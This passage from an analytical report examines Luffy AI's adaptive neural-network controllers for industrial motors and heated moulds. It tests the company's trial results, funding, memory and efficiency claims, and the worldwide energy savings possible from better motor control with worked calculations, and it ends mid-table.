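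For targets of 200 and 150 degrees, the first zone needs 200 + 200 = 400 watts and the second needs 150 − 200 = −50 watts. The second zone receives more heat from the first than it can lose, so the mould has to cool it. If the first target rises by 10 degrees, the first zone needs 50 watts more heating and the second needs 40 watts more cooling, even though the second target has not changed.

In a larger grid, a zone can respond very differently depending on its neighbours. Raising every zone by one degree takes 1 extra watt per zone. Raising a single zone in the middle by one degree while its four neighbours hold their temperature takes 17 extra watts, and that zone settles 17 times faster. A PI controller that measures only its own zone must handle both situations with the same pair of gains, and every correction in a neighbouring zone acts as a disturbance. Luffy AI adds that a mould may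 have to follow any of hundreds of temperature profiles, so the pattern of hot and cool neighbours keeps changing.

An unofficial copy of Luffy AI's *Bio-mimetic AI for robotics and industrial process control* gives three results for Surface Generation: 10% better energy efficiency, 33% less compressed air and a 40% improvement in temperature tolerance. The last figure could mean, for example, that zones stayed within 3 degrees of their targets instead of 5. Carr told IoT Insider about an energy gain of "nearly 10%" and less manual tuning in injection moulding, probably from the same trial. Built In's company profile, *Luffy AI*, reports that a controller shortened calibration in a composites process at a British manufacturer, but gives no figure.

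The first two results may overlap. Compressors use a lot of electricity. If compressed air accounted for 30% of the energy used to make each part, using a third less air would by itself cut the total by 10%.

Luffy AI has not stated which controller its system replaced, how long the trial lasted, how many parts or temperature profiles it covered, or who took the measurements. The old controller matters most because, if it treated each zone separately, any controller that set all the heater powers together could have stopped neighbouring zones from heating and cooling against each other. Model predictive control can do that with equations like the one above. Running the same neural network with its weights frozen would show how much of the gain came from plasticity.

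The trial is still useful evidence that a customer let the company's software control a real machine, but weak evidence of how the software would perform on motors. A mould's temperature changes over seconds or minutes, so its controller has far more time to calculate than a motor's current loop. A single motor also has no neighbouring zones to coordinate, so the most obvious saving has no equivalent there.

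### The 2024 money and the 2025 sales figures

In June 2024 Momenta (2024), another investor in industrial technology, announced that it had led a further investment in the company, again without giving an amount. Momenta's managing partner, Michael Dolbec, had become a director of Luffy AI the month before. Momenta and Chrysalix both named petrochemicals, manufacturing, chemicals, metals and mining, and aviation as markets for the technology, but neither mentioned electric motors.

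Motors had become one of Luffy AI's two main targets by 26 March 2025, when Carr presented the company to investors at the London Stock Exchange. The *DBT Deep Tech Lookbook*, the Department for Business and Trade's booklet for the event, lists furnaces as the other. It puts the market Luffy AI could soon reach at about $780 million for furnace control and $274 million for industrial motors. The funding round some 15 months later was promoted mainly on motors, the smaller of the two markets.

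The booklet also contains the most detailed business figures that the company has made available:

| Item | Amount | Status in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed round of 2024 | £4.6 million | Raised |
| Pilots | £495,000 | Signed |
| Annual recurring revenue | £315,000 | Under negotiation |
| Annual recurring revenue by the end of 2025 | Over £1 million | Forecast |
| Series A | £10 million | Sought |

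The Department for Business and Trade accepted no responsibility for the accuracy of these figures. The first can be partly checked against Luffy AI's accounts. According to Endole's *Luffy Ai Limited*, a summary of the company's filings, Luffy AI's cash rose from about £0.2 million to £2.87 million during 2024, and its net assets, meaning what it owned minus what it owed, rose by £3.22 million, to £3.28 million. The company issued new shares that August. Its number of employees rose from 11 to 16.

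If Luffy received the whole £4.6 million for shares that year, it must have lost about £1.4 million to end up with those net assets. A loss of roughly £100,000 per employee is plausible for a technology company with few sales, so the accounts are consistent with the £4.6 million. They would also fit a smaller round and a smaller loss.

Luffy AI's accounts can't be used to check its sales because they omit turnover, as British law allows for small companies. Pilot fees also stop when a trial ends, whereas recurring revenue comes from contracts that the company expects to continue from year to year. In March 2025 customers had yet to sign the £315,000 of recurring contracts. Even with all of them signed, Luffy AI would have needed another £685,000 a year within nine months to reach its forecast. It has not announced whether it reached that forecast, and The Next Web reported in July 2026 that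 the company did not disclose its revenue to date.

The £495,000 of signed pilots is the clearest sign that customers were willing to pay for trials. The booklet describes two commercial pilots as under way, one with "a major German automation company" and one with an international metals company. It doesn't name either customer or give the total number of pilots, their length or the conditions for a full contract. The German pilot could matter most for motors if the customer makes drives, because a drive's manufacturer normally controls its software.

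In an undated Royal Academy of Engineering profile, Obadaj Zaher, Luffy AI's vice-president of product management, described repeat sales as a stage the company was still moving towards. The Academy wrote that the next milestone was to prove "true product–market fit" in the two main product lines, meaning that enough customers want each product.

By spring 2026, according to IoT Insider, Luffy AI was working with large industrial partners on logistics systems, wastewater pumping, and heating and cooling networks, all of which use motors. In July, Carr said the company had "already proven what's possible with AI motor control". Tech.eu's *Luffy secures £8.1M to scale real-time adaptive control technology* (2026) and Young both published the statement, but neither included a measurement from a motor.

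### What fits into 10 kilobytes

Carr told IoT Insider that the company's software sometimes needs as little as 10 kilobytes of memory. That is tiny by the standards of modern AI, but it is enough for a useful controller. The Hebbian rule described earlier needs six numbers per connection. At 2 bytes each, a connection takes 12 bytes, so 10 kilobytes hold about 850 connections. With five inputs and two outputs, that leaves room for two hidden layers of 25 units each:

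5 × 25 + 25 × 25 + 25 × 2 = 800 connections

Storing each number in 1 byte would double the capacity, but rounding would interfere with learning. A 1-byte weight between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values, about 0.008 apart. If the rule produces a change of 0.001, rounding leaves the stored weight the same, and even a thousand such changes in a row may have no effect. With 2 bytes, the values are about 0.00003 apart, so changes this small are stored.

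Other design choices would change how many connections fit. If the connections share 50 rules, each needs only its weight and 1 byte to identify its rule, and about 3,200 fit. A sparse network, which Luffy AI says it uses, may also have to record which units each connection joins. Two extra bytes per connection for that would reduce the earlier figure of 850 to about 730. Chrysalix's 2022 announcement described control systems that "constantly learn and evolve their structure". If connections appear and disappear while the machine is running, the software needs a record of which units they join and a rule for changing it. IoT Insider's later description mentions only internal parameters that adjust.

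Sparse connections suit a heated mould. In a mould with 100 zones, linking every temperature to every heater takes 10,000 connections, or about 120 kilobytes. Linking each heater only to its own zone and the zones next to it takes fewer than 500, which fit in 6 kilobytes.

The figure of 10 kilobytes probably does not describe the network in a motor drive. An unofficial copy of Luffy AI's home page divides the products into three sizes. The last column below applies the 12-byte calculation to each of them:

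| Where the network runs | Memory | Cycles per second | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives and other embedded boards | Under 1 kB | Over 100 | Up to 85 |
| Industrial control computers | 1 to 25 kB | 10 to 100 | 85 to 2,100 |
| Plant-wide optimisers | Over 25 kB | Under 10 | Over 2,100 |

A network for a drive would therefore have at most 85 connections at this precision. Updating and using them all takes about 510 multiplications, or about 23 microseconds at the rate Li and colleagues measured on a Danfoss drive. That is short enough even for a current loop that repeats every 100 microseconds. The full 850 connections would take about 230 microseconds, which is too long for that loop but easily short enough for a speed loop that repeats every 2 milliseconds.

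Current loops repeat thousands of times a second, so a network that runs a few hundred times a second could not replace one. It could sit above the conventional loops and adjust their gains, the flux or the target speed. The company may also have faster versions, since a cycle rate of "over 100" sets no upper limit. But if its networks do sit above the conventional loops, the drive's proven current control would stay in place, and a poor decision by the network would do less immediate harm.

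Networks of this size can do useful work, since the Danfoss drive ran on 78 connections, although with fixed weights. In its job advertisement *Senior AI Software Engineer (Research and Development)* (2025), Luffy AI gave "TinyML" as another name for its field. Many other groups work on TinyML, the general term for machine learning on very small processors. Luffy AI would differ from them if its networks could keep learning reliably in so little memory.

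Carr's other comparison, that the software runs on a fraction of one Raspberry Pi core, is less informative. A core of the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, runs at 1.5 GHz, so a tenth of one core provides 150 million clock cycles a second, more than the 100 million of the drive processor in the earlier example.

### The claim of 400 times greater efficiency

In 2020 Carr promised that Luffy AI would offer more "Capability per Watt" than other AI, and SXSW London's speaker profile *Matt Carr* promises the "highest intelligence-per-kB AI". Capability and intelligence have no agreed units, so nobody can check these claims.

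The claims about computing are more definite, but the figures vary. Built In describes the networks as "over 800 times more computationally efficient" but doesn't indicate what they were compared with. The March 2025 booklet gives a figure of 400 times, compared with deep learning (neural networks with many layers). A year later, Carr gave IoT Insider a range of 100 to 400 times. The range is the most believable figure because the saving must depend on the task.

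Young reported in July 2026 that Luffy AI's software has "up to 400 times greater efficiency than traditional approaches", while The Next Web limits the comparison to traditional deep learning. The difference matters because the traditional approach to motor control is a PI controller, which needs about two multiplications per cycle. A plastic network with 85 connections needs some 255 times as many, so Luffy AI's software can be efficient only compared with other neural networks.

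Even then, the result depends on which network is used for comparison. A plastic network that needs 510 multiplications would be 400 times more efficient than one that needs 204,000, which corresponds to two hidden layers of about 450 units each. Li and colleagues controlled a motor's current with a network that had two layers of six units each. Their network cannot adapt in service, but it shows that ordinary deep learning does not always need a large network. The best network in the Paderborn group's search had about 36,000 times as many connections as theirs, so a supplier could obtain almost any ratio by choosing a sufficiently oversized network for comparison.

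If the figure of 400 times refers to training, published research offers little support for it. In the shortened-leg tests by Dittrich and colleagues, the plastic networks had more simulated practice than the conventionally trained ones.

Efficient computing alone would not noticeably lower the electricity bill, because a drive's processor might use a watt or less while the motor uses thousands.

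Luffy AI could settle the question by publishing a task, a required accuracy, and the smallest plastic, recurrent and fixed networks that achieve it, with the computing time of each on the same processor. The two white papers its website has advertised would be a natural place for this comparison. A published patent application could also help, because it has to explain the invention clearly enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and for a plastic network that would have to include the learning rule. The booklet lists patenting among the uses of the 2024 money but doesn't identify a patent.

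## The £8.1 million funding round of July 2026

Luffy AI announced an £8.1 million Series A (€9.5 million, according to Tech.eu, 2026) on 7 July 2026. A Series A is usually a young company's first large sale of shares to professional investors after its seed funding. BGF led the round, and MIG Capital of Munich was the other new investor. Existing shareholders Bow Capital, Chrysalix, Momenta and the UK Innovation & Science Seed Fund (UKI2S) also took part.

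### Where the money came from

Five banks, including Barclays and HSBC, founded BGF in 2011 to supply growing British companies with capital. It invests mostly its own money. Of the £304 million it put into new deals in 2025, £286 million came from its balance sheet. It takes only minority stakes and does not have to sell them by the end of a fixed fund term. Its first investment in an early-stage company is normally between £3 million and £10 million. In 2025 it made five such investments, averaging £5 million.

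MIG Capital raises all its money from private individuals, according to the investor directory Altss. Nemitz (2026) reported in *Luffy AI Raises 8.1 Million Pounds* that three of MIG's funds together invested £1.5 million, about 19% of the round. That is a small investment for MIG, which has put more than €770 million into nearly 60 start-ups, or about €13 million each, according to VC Magazin's *MIG Capital*.

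The other five investors' contributions are not public. If BGF kept to its usual range, it invested at least £3 million, so the four existing shareholders together invested at most £3.6 million.

Bow Capital is an early-stage fund that the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Vivek Ranadivé set up with the University of California. The university's *UC Investments will anchor fund led by Vivek Ranadivé* puts its commitment at $250 million. Chrysalix raises money from industrial companies. The investors in one Chrysalix fund of nearly $100 million include Caterpillar, Hitachi Construction Machinery, Hyundai Motor, the oil company Petronas and the mining company South32, although this may not be the fund that holds the Luffy AI shares. Companies like these run large numbers of pumps and conveyors, so introductions to them could help Luffy AI. Momenta describes itself as an "Industrial Impact" venture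 capital firm in Assembly Line's *Momenta leads Investment in Luffy AI, Adaptive AI for Industrial Optimization*. It is unclear who funds it.

UKI2S, a government-backed fund managed by the private firm Future Planet Capital, brings public money into the round. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) helped to found the fund in 2003 and announced a further £20 million for it in June 2026, bringing UKAEA's total contribution to £28 million. The UK Space Agency added £9.25 million and the Ministry of Defence £4 million at the same time, and the fund can now invest £150 million. Because UKAEA helps to finance UKI2S and Luffy AI is a UKAEA spinout, the fund's support is a less independent judgement of the company than BGF's.

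### How much an investment proves

BGF and MIG probably saw confidential results from Luffy AI's pilots before they invested. Their decision is some evidence that those results were promising, but it doesn't show which machines the results came from. The four existing shareholders knew the company better but also had earlier investments to protect.

Venture investors can also back a company that they expect to fail, because one large success can cover many losses. Deutsche Börse's *MIG Capital AG continues to grow* reports that MIG's funds had by then paid out about €1.1 billion, including about €750 million from an early stake in the vaccine maker BioNTech. For example, a £1.5 million stake with a one-in-ten chance of returning twenty times the money, and nothing otherwise, returns £3 million on average. Buying it is sensible even though the investor will probably lose the money.

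### The investors' reasons

BGF's main reason for investing was the prospect of saving engineers' time. Kate Ronayne, the BGF investor who spoke of overturning a 100-year norm, told Young that the technology reduces reliance on specialists through "a self-commissioning, one-size-fits-all approach". She also praised the company's steps to validate its technology, without describing them.

Nicolas Rose-André, an investment manager at MIG, stressed that Luffy AI's networks are practical inside machines because they need little data and computing power. Rose-André also stressed that motors use so much of the world's electricity that the opportunity to save some of it is "enormous", and cited the quality of the team.

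These are separate bets, because a drive could deliver either benefit without the other.

"One-size-fits-all" is the boldest of these phrases. According to an unofficial copy of its home page, Luffy AI offers to work with each customer's team on "system models and a training curriculum". If every type of machine needs this preparation, specialists still do the work, but before delivery instead of on the factory floor. The time per machine then depends on how many machines share a simulation. Suppose building and testing one takes 200 hours. That is 72 seconds per pump for 10,000 identical pumps, but for a single unusual conveyor it is far more than the few hours of hand tuning it would replace. The approach therefore suits mass-produced equipment much better than one-off machines, unless a network trained once works on all of them.

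### What Luffy AI did not disclose

The Next Web noted that Luffy AI disclosed neither its valuation nor its revenue to date. As an illustration, if the investors bought a fifth of the company, a common proportion in a Series A, the round would value it at about £40 million, including the new money.

Press reports of the announcement also lack several facts that a buyer of the product would want:

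- the names of any customers, and the number of pilots
- any measured saving of electricity or commissioning time on a motor
- the controller that the networks were compared with
- a price, or a date when the first product goes on sale

Customers often insist on confidentiality during a trial, which could explain the missing names, but confidentiality would not prevent the company from publishing results from its own test bench.

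### What the money has to pay for

The company plans to turn successful proofs of concept and pilots into what Tech.eu describes as long-term partnerships with major industrial brands. Matthew Carr said the money would "scale up our delivery and rollout". So the investors are paying mainly for sales and engineering work with customers, and less for basic research.

Luffy AI is starting with industrial pumps, fans and conveyors. Later it wants to control heating processes and the position of robots and drones. The company began with drones and heated moulds, so these later plans would return it to its early areas of work. In positioning, it would also compete with servo drives, some of which already tune themselves continuously.

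Luffy AI had been seeking £10 million in March 2025, so it raised 81% of that sum some 15 months later. How long the money lasts depends mostly on hiring. The following estimates assume a team of about 20 and a cost of £110,000 a year for each person, including salary, taxes, equipment and premises:

| Size of team | Yearly cost | Estimated duration of £8.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 | £2.2 million | 3.7 years, to early 2030 |
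| Grows steadily to 40 in the first year, then stays there | £3.3 million, then £4.4 million | 2.1 years, to summer 2028 |

These figures leave out customers' payments and any cash the company already had, though it may not have had much. It had £2.87 million at the end of 2024, and at the same cost per person, it would have spent about £2.6 million in the 18 months before the round with its 2024 staff of 16.

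The missing £1.9 million would have paid for a team of 20 for another ten months. The extra time could matter if a large manufacturer takes two or three years to approve new software for its drives. However, BGF can invest again. In 2025 it put £113 million into companies that it or its funds already backed, and it supported the medical company OrganOx through seven funding rounds in six years.

### How the software could reach a motor

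A pilot can run on any hardware that suits the trial, but a product needs a standard way to be installed in customers' machines. The most direct way is to license the network to a drive maker, which would build it into the drive's firmware (the program stored in the device) and pay Luffy AI a fee per drive or per year of use. The factory would pay indirectly, through the price of the drive. The copy of Luffy AI's home page lists microprocessor firmware and "next-gen intelligent devices" as uses for its smallest networks.

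Running inside the drive, the network could use the drive's measurements and adjust the drive's gains and flux without extra hardware. The business could also grow quickly. At a hypothetical fee of £2 per drive, a million drives a year would bring in £2 million, almost enough to pay for a team of 20.

A small number of drive makers would decide whether to license Luffy AI's technology, and they could develop something similar themselves or get it from a chip supplier. ABB has its own energy optimiser, Danfoss helped to develop a small neural controller, and the chip maker Analog Devices is working on AI tuning. Luffy AI would need clearly better results, or patents that are hard to work around, to charge much for a licence.

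An update could also bring the software to drives already in service, so Luffy AI would not have to wait for factories to replace them. The factory's owner would pay for it, once or by subscription, probably through the manufacturer. But the supplier would have to test the update on every model, older models may have little spare memory or computing time, and the owner would be changing a drive that already works. ABB lets users program their own functions in some drives without an external controller. A very small network that adjusts only the target speed might fit there without new firmware, if the programming tools allow enough arithmetic.

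Luffy AI could avoid the drive makers with a separate controller, or with software on a control computer the factory already has. The controller would read the pressure, flow or speed and send the drive a new target over the factory's network. The owner would pay for the software, the installation and any new hardware. One product could work with several brands of drive, but it could change only the settings a drive accepts from outside. The company's mid-sized networks are fast enough for a pressure loop. Someone has to connect and test the controller, which uses up part of the promised saving in engineers' time.

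The company's emphasis on major industrial brands best fits a licensing arrangement, but these brands could equally be manufacturers that want better control of their own factories.

The company that pays for self-tuning also has to benefit from it. A machine builder that commissions 500 conveyors a year would save £80,000 if self-tuning cut two hours, at £80 an hour, from each. The builder should pay no more than that per year, and less if the drive's existing self-tuning already saves one of the two hours. Lower electricity bills benefit the factory that runs the conveyor, so the builder gains from them only if the factory will pay more for an efficient machine. A licence therefore depends on a drive maker being able to persuade its customers of the saving, which again requires measurements.

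### Other investments in AI for machines

Some other companies that apply AI to physical equipment have raised far more than Luffy AI. The comparison below includes one round from 2025 because the company that raised it, like Luffy AI, is British and sells efficiency improvements.

| Company | Date | Amount | What it develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrightAI, California | November 2026 | $97 million | Sensors, robots and drones that inspect infrastructure |
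| Luffy AI, Oxfordshire | July 2026 | £8.1 million | Adaptive control of motors |
| Stanhope AI, London | February 2026 | $8 million | Brain-inspired adaptive AI for the physical world |
| Literal Labs, Newcastle | 2025 | £4.6 million | AI that needs less computing |

BrightAI's round was roughly nine times the size of Luffy AI's. Stanciuc (2026), in *BrightAI raises $97M to put AI sensors and robots on pipes*, reported that BrightAI's platform runs at more than 50,000 sites and that its investors included GE Vernova, an energy company that was already a customer. A customer that buys shares has usually seen the product work on its own equipment. None of the investors in Luffy AI's round has said it is also a customer.

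Both companies run AI on the device without a constant internet connection, but BrightAI's sensors look for faults, and people then decide what to repair. A false alarm wastes an inspection, whereas a wrong output from a motor controller can stop a production line or damage a machine, so customers need more evidence before they hand over control. Carr said in July that AI had yet to make a substantial impact in industry "beyond predictive maintenance and dashboards". BrightAI's business is close to predictive maintenance, which means finding faults before they cause a breakdown, so its larger round fits Carr's account of where industry already accepts AI.

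Stanhope AI is closer in size and purpose. Paladin Capital Group's *Stanhope AI Raises $8M as “Real World AI Model” Gains Momentum* (2026) describes a seed round, an earlier stage than Luffy AI's, for a company that also bases its adaptive AI on ideas from the brain. Frontline Ventures led the round, and a University College London fund invested again. Luffy AI is therefore not the only British company to attract money for this idea, though its focus on motors gives it a narrower first market. Literal Labs, a Newcastle University spinout, raised its £4.6 million to speed up product development and planned to launch its first product later in 2025 (Newcastle University, 2025).

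Luffy AI's round was small for a British AI company in a year of heavy investment. Business Quarter's *Foreign investors put nearly £10bn into UK growth companies* (2026) reports research by Barclays and Beauhurst on the first half of 2026, when AI companies accounted for 44% of foreign-backed deals and the money was increasingly going into larger rounds. Luffy AI's £8.1 million is less than a thousandth of what foreign investors put into UK growth companies in those six months. The amount is reasonable for software that needs neither a data centre nor a factory, but it leaves little room for a long delay with a large customer.

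### After the announcement

News and web searches in early December 2026 found no customer, product or test result that Luffy AI had announced since the round. Five months is a short time for a drive maker to test new firmware, and too short to measure a pump's savings across all the seasons, so the lack of news is not evidence that the pilots failed. But Carr's July claim about motor control still had no published measurement to support it.

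## How much electricity better motor control can save

Luffy AI's energy case starts from the share of the world's electricity that electric motors consume, which The Next Web reported as around half. It also reported that most motors run inefficiently. If both claims are right, a small improvement in motor control could save a lot of electricity. The saving has to come from changing the motor's speed or flux, because a controller's tuning gains barely affect how much electricity a motor uses when running steadily.

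### Half the world's electricity

The figure of one half comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, and from 4E, its programme on energy-efficient equipment. Waide and Brunner (2011) presented what they called the first global analysis of the subject in an IEA working paper, *Energy-Efficiency Policy Opportunities for Electric Motor-Driven Systems*. They estimated that motors and the machines they drive used 43 to 46% of all electricity. They expected this consumption to reach 13,360 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2030 without new policies.

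4E's motor group, called EMSA, now keeps the count. 4E EMSA (2025) put consumption in 2023 at 13,462 TWh, or 53% of the world's 25,188 TWh. Consumption therefore passed the 2030 forecast seven years early, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same machines. The newer one covers far more than factories:

| Sector | Electricity used by motor systems in 2023 | Share of the sector's electricity |
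|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7,740 TWh | 72% |
| Buildings | 4,597 TWh | 36% |
| Agriculture | 702 TWh | 87% |
| Transport | 423 TWh | 86% |

The figure for buildings includes refrigerators, air conditioners and ceiling fans, and the one for transport includes electric cars. Industrial motor systems use 31% of the world's electricity, so IoT Insider's article on Matthew Carr overstated the share when it gave roughly half for industrial motors alone. Controls, Drives & Automation's *ABB speed controlled tech uptake* cites a lower IEA figure of about 25% for industrial motor systems, and CLASP's *Maximizing Motor Efficiency to Minimize Emissions* gives only around 30% for motor systems of every kind. The figures probably cover different sets of machines. The industrial pumps, fans and conveyors that Luffy AI is targeting first use at most a quarter to a third of the world's electricity.

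### Do most motors run inefficiently?

Waide and Brunner found that most of the world's motors draw less than 0.75 kilowatts, in products such as refrigerators, extractor fans and computer hard drives, and that together these motors use only about 9% of motor electricity. Motors above 375 kilowatts make up 0.03% of all motors and use 23%. Motors between those sizes use the rest, about two thirds, and industrial drives mostly serve motors in this range.

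Motors also waste less than the claim suggests. According to Waide and Brunner, an average motor is only a few percentage points less efficient than the best one of the same power. Using the best available motors everywhere would save 4 to 5% of motor electricity. Improving the rest of the system would typically save another 15 to 25%, because valves, belts, gears, pipes and badly sized pumps lose more energy than the motor does. 4E EMSA (2026) still estimates the total potential savings at 20 to 30%, and says the necessary know-how is available but not widely applied.

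An average of 25% does not show that most systems are inefficient, since half might be able to save 50% and the other half nothing. The closest support for "most" comes from ABB's *Industrial energy efficiency* (2026), which says the majority of the world's 300 million industrial motors operate below optimal efficiency. ABB sells replacements for those motors, and the 300 million is its own estimate. "Below optimal" would also include a motor only one percentage point short of the best.

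Rinnovabili reported that ABB also reviewed over 10,500 of its customers' motor systems between November 2024 and May 2025 and found average potential savings of 43% in the 5,900 it gave priority. The savings come to about 160 megawatt-hours a year per system, which implies machines drawing some 42 kilowatts around the clock. Because ABB is a supplier and the machines it selected were large and busy, the average is weak evidence of what a typical motor could save.

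IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) found that two thirds of countries have no mandatory standards for industrial motors. ABB, citing the IEA, says such standards cover three fifths of industrial motors. Both figures can be right if the countries with standards have most of the motors. Even where standards apply, they don't address waste outside the motor, such as that caused by a half-closed valve. The evidence supports the claim that many motor systems waste electricity, mostly outside the motor, which is narrower than the claim in the press. How much of that waste a controller can prevent depends on what the controller changes.

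### Fitting a drive to a fixed-speed motor

The largest saving comes from giving a drive to a motor that had none. In a fan, or a pump that only pushes water around a closed circuit, the flow is proportional to the speed and the pressure to the speed squared. Power is flow times pressure, so it rises with the cube of the speed:

power at 80% speed = 0.8³ = 0.512, or about 51% of full power

Without a drive, operators usually reduce the flow by partly closing a valve while the pump keeps running at full speed. Suppose the pump's pressure at full speed is 125% of its rated value with the valve shut, and falls with the square of the flow to 100% at full flow. At 80% flow, the pressure is then 109% and the power is 0.8 × 1.09, or 87% of its rated value. The drive saves about 41% compared with the valve.

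The cube law fails when a pump has to lift water. The height of the lift stays the same however slowly the water moves. If lifting takes 60% of the pressure at full flow and friction takes 40%, the pressure needed at 80% flow is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.856

and the power is 0.8 × 0.856, or 68%. All these figures assume that the pump's own efficiency stays constant:

| Method of delivering 80% of full flow | Power, friction only | Power, 60% lift |
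|---|---|---|
| Valve, with the pump at full speed | 87% | 87% |
| Drive, with the valve open | 51% | 68% |

The drive's advantage over the valve drops to 21%. The speed also has to be set more carefully, because this pump has to run at about 90% speed to deliver 80% flow. At 80% speed it delivers only 55% flow, and at 69% speed it moves no water, although the motor still uses electricity.

Conveyors are different because their torque hardly depends on speed, so their power is proportional to speed. A belt at 80% speed draws about 80% of the power but takes 25% longer to move the same goods, so it uses the same energy per tonne. Savings come from slowing or stopping the belt when it is nearly empty.

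A drive saves nothing on a machine that always runs at full output, and it adds losses of its own. Waide and Brunner advise against fitting one in such cases. ABB's *Put efficiency first with LV Titanium Variable Speed Motors* puts the typical saving from matching motor speed to need at around 25%, and reports that less than a quarter of industrial motors have a drive.

An ordinary drive already delivers this saving, so it should not count as a benefit of a neural network. Luffy AI could claim some of it if easier commissioning persuaded more owners to buy drives. Suppose a drive cuts a fan's consumption from 6 kilowatts to 4.5 for 4,000 hours a year. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, the owner saves £1,200 a year. If self-tuning also saves two hours of an engineer's time at £80 an hour, the drive pays for itself about seven weeks sooner. That helps, but it is unlikely to persuade many more owners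 to buy one. Waide and Brunner mostly list other obstacles, such as buyers not knowing about the savings and companies keeping separate budgets for buying and running equipment.

### Choosing a lower speed or pressure

Even with a drive, someone has to choose the motor's speed, and owners often set it higher than necessary to leave a margin. Under the cube law, running a fan 1% slower saves about 3% of its power, and running it 5% slower saves 14%.

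A self-tuning controller could look for the lowest speed that still does the job, but it needs permission to change the target speed and measurements that show whether the job is being done. For a ventilation fan, those measurements have to come from the building, because the fan's current and speed don't show whether people in the furthest room have enough air.

In one example from the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), a Swedish municipal company that manages over 600 schools cut electricity use by around 10% after adopting AI-based building control. The system uses data from nearly 10,000 sensors, along with weather forecasts and electricity tariffs, to choose new heating and ventilation settings every 15 minutes. Such a slow cycle does not require a network inside the drive. The saving also depended on information from across the buildings, and a self-contained motor controller would have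 much less of it.

Luffy AI is also working with partners on wastewater pumping. A pumping station has to move a given volume of water, so the useful measure is energy per cubic metre. The lifting pump in the example above uses 14% less energy per cubic metre at 80% flow than at full flow, but the station can run it at 80% only when inflow is low enough to allow the longer running time.

An engineer can also program a conventional drive to lower its pressure target when demand falls, using a fixed schedule or a simple rule. A neural network would have to save more than that, for instance by adjusting the target when the best pressure changes as filters clog or pipes narrow.

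### Lowering the flux

The remaining saving comes from lowering the motor's magnetic flux at light load. The pump or fan still does the same work, so the saving cannot exceed the motor's losses, and in practice it is only part of them.

Take an 11-kilowatt motor running at a quarter of its rated load with an efficiency of 88%:

- output: 2.75 kW
- input: 2.75 / 0.88 = 3.13 kW
- losses: 0.38 kW

If better flux control cuts the losses by a fifth, it saves about 0.075 kilowatts, or 2.4% of the input power. Over 4,000 hours that comes to 300 kilowatt-hours, worth £60 at 20p per kilowatt-hour.

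Adjusting the flux saves almost no electricity near full load. In the earlier example of a lightly loaded motor, which started with 4 amperes of flux current and 1 of torque current, the stator windings produced the least heat when the two currents were equal. When the load requires 4 amperes of torque current, the two are already equal at the normal flux. At heavier loads, equal currents would require more flux than the motor's iron can usefully carry, so the normal flux is about right.

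Light loads also add little to the electricity bill. If the same motor runs at full load with 91% efficiency for half its hours and at quarter load for the other half, saving 2.4% during the quarter-load hours cuts its total electricity use by 0.5%.

In about 2013, AC Kinetics, a company in New York State, made a pitch much like Luffy AI's for software that didn't use neural networks. Drives & Controls' *‘Third era’ for drives could cut motor energy use by 40%* reported that the software ran on standard drive hardware, configured itself to the motor and the application, and cut energy use by 10 to 40% on top of the usual saving from a drive. The company put the saving in steady running at 10%.

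A 10% saving is not possible on most working motors. A motor that is 88% efficient loses 12% of its input, so the software would have to remove five sixths of the losses. A 10% saving is more plausible at a very light load, because if efficiency has dropped to 70%, cutting the losses by a third is enough.

The company's in-house measurements also suggest a light load. With its software, the motor's casing ran at about 27°C, compared with 43 to 49°C with three ordinary drives at the same output. If the room was at 21°C, the casing's temperature rise above it fell by about three quarters, and the heat from the motor fell by roughly the same proportion. Lower flux could reduce heat that much in a motor that is almost idling, but could hardly do so in one near its rated load. AC Kinetics also cited tests at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory in which its controller used significantly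 less energy than leading drives, but the published account gives neither the load nor the measured saving.

The larger figures were for machines that change speed often. The company claimed up to 50% less energy use during speed changes, and its president, Neil Singer, said frequent changes brought the biggest benefit. A pump or fan that holds one speed for hours makes few such changes. Singer also explained that ordinary drives leave room for savings because their automatic tuning is cautious, to keep the motor from stalling when, for example, debris enters a pump. Any controller that lowers the motor's magnetic flux further, including a neural one, gives up some of that protection.

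The limit set by a motor's losses can also be used to check other claims. Environment+Energy Leader's *Spotlight On* (2020) reported that Turntide Technologies, which makes a different type of motor with its own controller, claimed 25% better efficiency than motors with drives. A gain that large is possible only if the existing motor and drive have a combined efficiency of 80% or less, since 80% × 1.25 is 100%.

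### The IEA's 2 to 6%

According to an IoT Insider interview, the IEA has said that AI in industrial devices could save 2% to 6% of energy in areas such as heating, ventilation and pumping. The interview does not name an IEA publication, but the likely source is *Energy and AI*. That report instead gives the 2% to 6% range for using AI to optimise whole production processes in energy-intensive industries such as steel and cement.

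The percentages there refer to all the energy a plant uses, much of it fuel for furnaces. ArcelorMittal saved 3% at a steel plant in Luxembourg, and a cement plant in Czechia saved 2.2%. These plants already had many sensors and automatic controls, and the software used their data to adjust the whole process. The estimate is therefore more relevant to Luffy AI's other market, furnace control, than to motors. The company's own result of nearly 10% came from a heated mould.

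The IEA estimates that widespread use of AI in heating and cooling buildings would save more than 300 TWh of electricity in 2035, about 5% of what heating and cooling will then consume. For light industry, such as electronics and machinery, the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* gives a saving of 8% by 2035. Both figures are for a scenario in which users overcome many of today's barriers to adoption, including missing data, skills and digital equipment. Neither shows how much of the saving would come from a better controller in a drive.

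A newer IEA analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), estimates that optimising production with AI could lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries. This estimate still covers whole plants.

The IEA expects AI to help most in large, connected systems such as power grids, big factories and commercial buildings. It expects AI to play a more limited role in small, older equipment with few digital connections, and gives individual vehicles and homes as examples. Luffy AI is betting that a small neural network can help a single pump with no digital connection. If it is right, some of its savings would be in addition to those the IEA estimates, but the IEA's percentages aren't evidence for Luffy AI's savings.

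### What self-tuning could add worldwide

The estimate below covers only industrial motors that already have a drive, so it leaves out the savings from fitting new ones. It assumes that every existing drive gets the improved controller, which makes it an upper limit rather than a forecast. Only the first figure comes from a published count. The share of electricity passing through drives is based on ABB's statement that less than a quarter of industrial motors have one, but that share could be higher if large motors are more likely to have drives. The other inputs are assumptions, cautious in one column and generous in the other.

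| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
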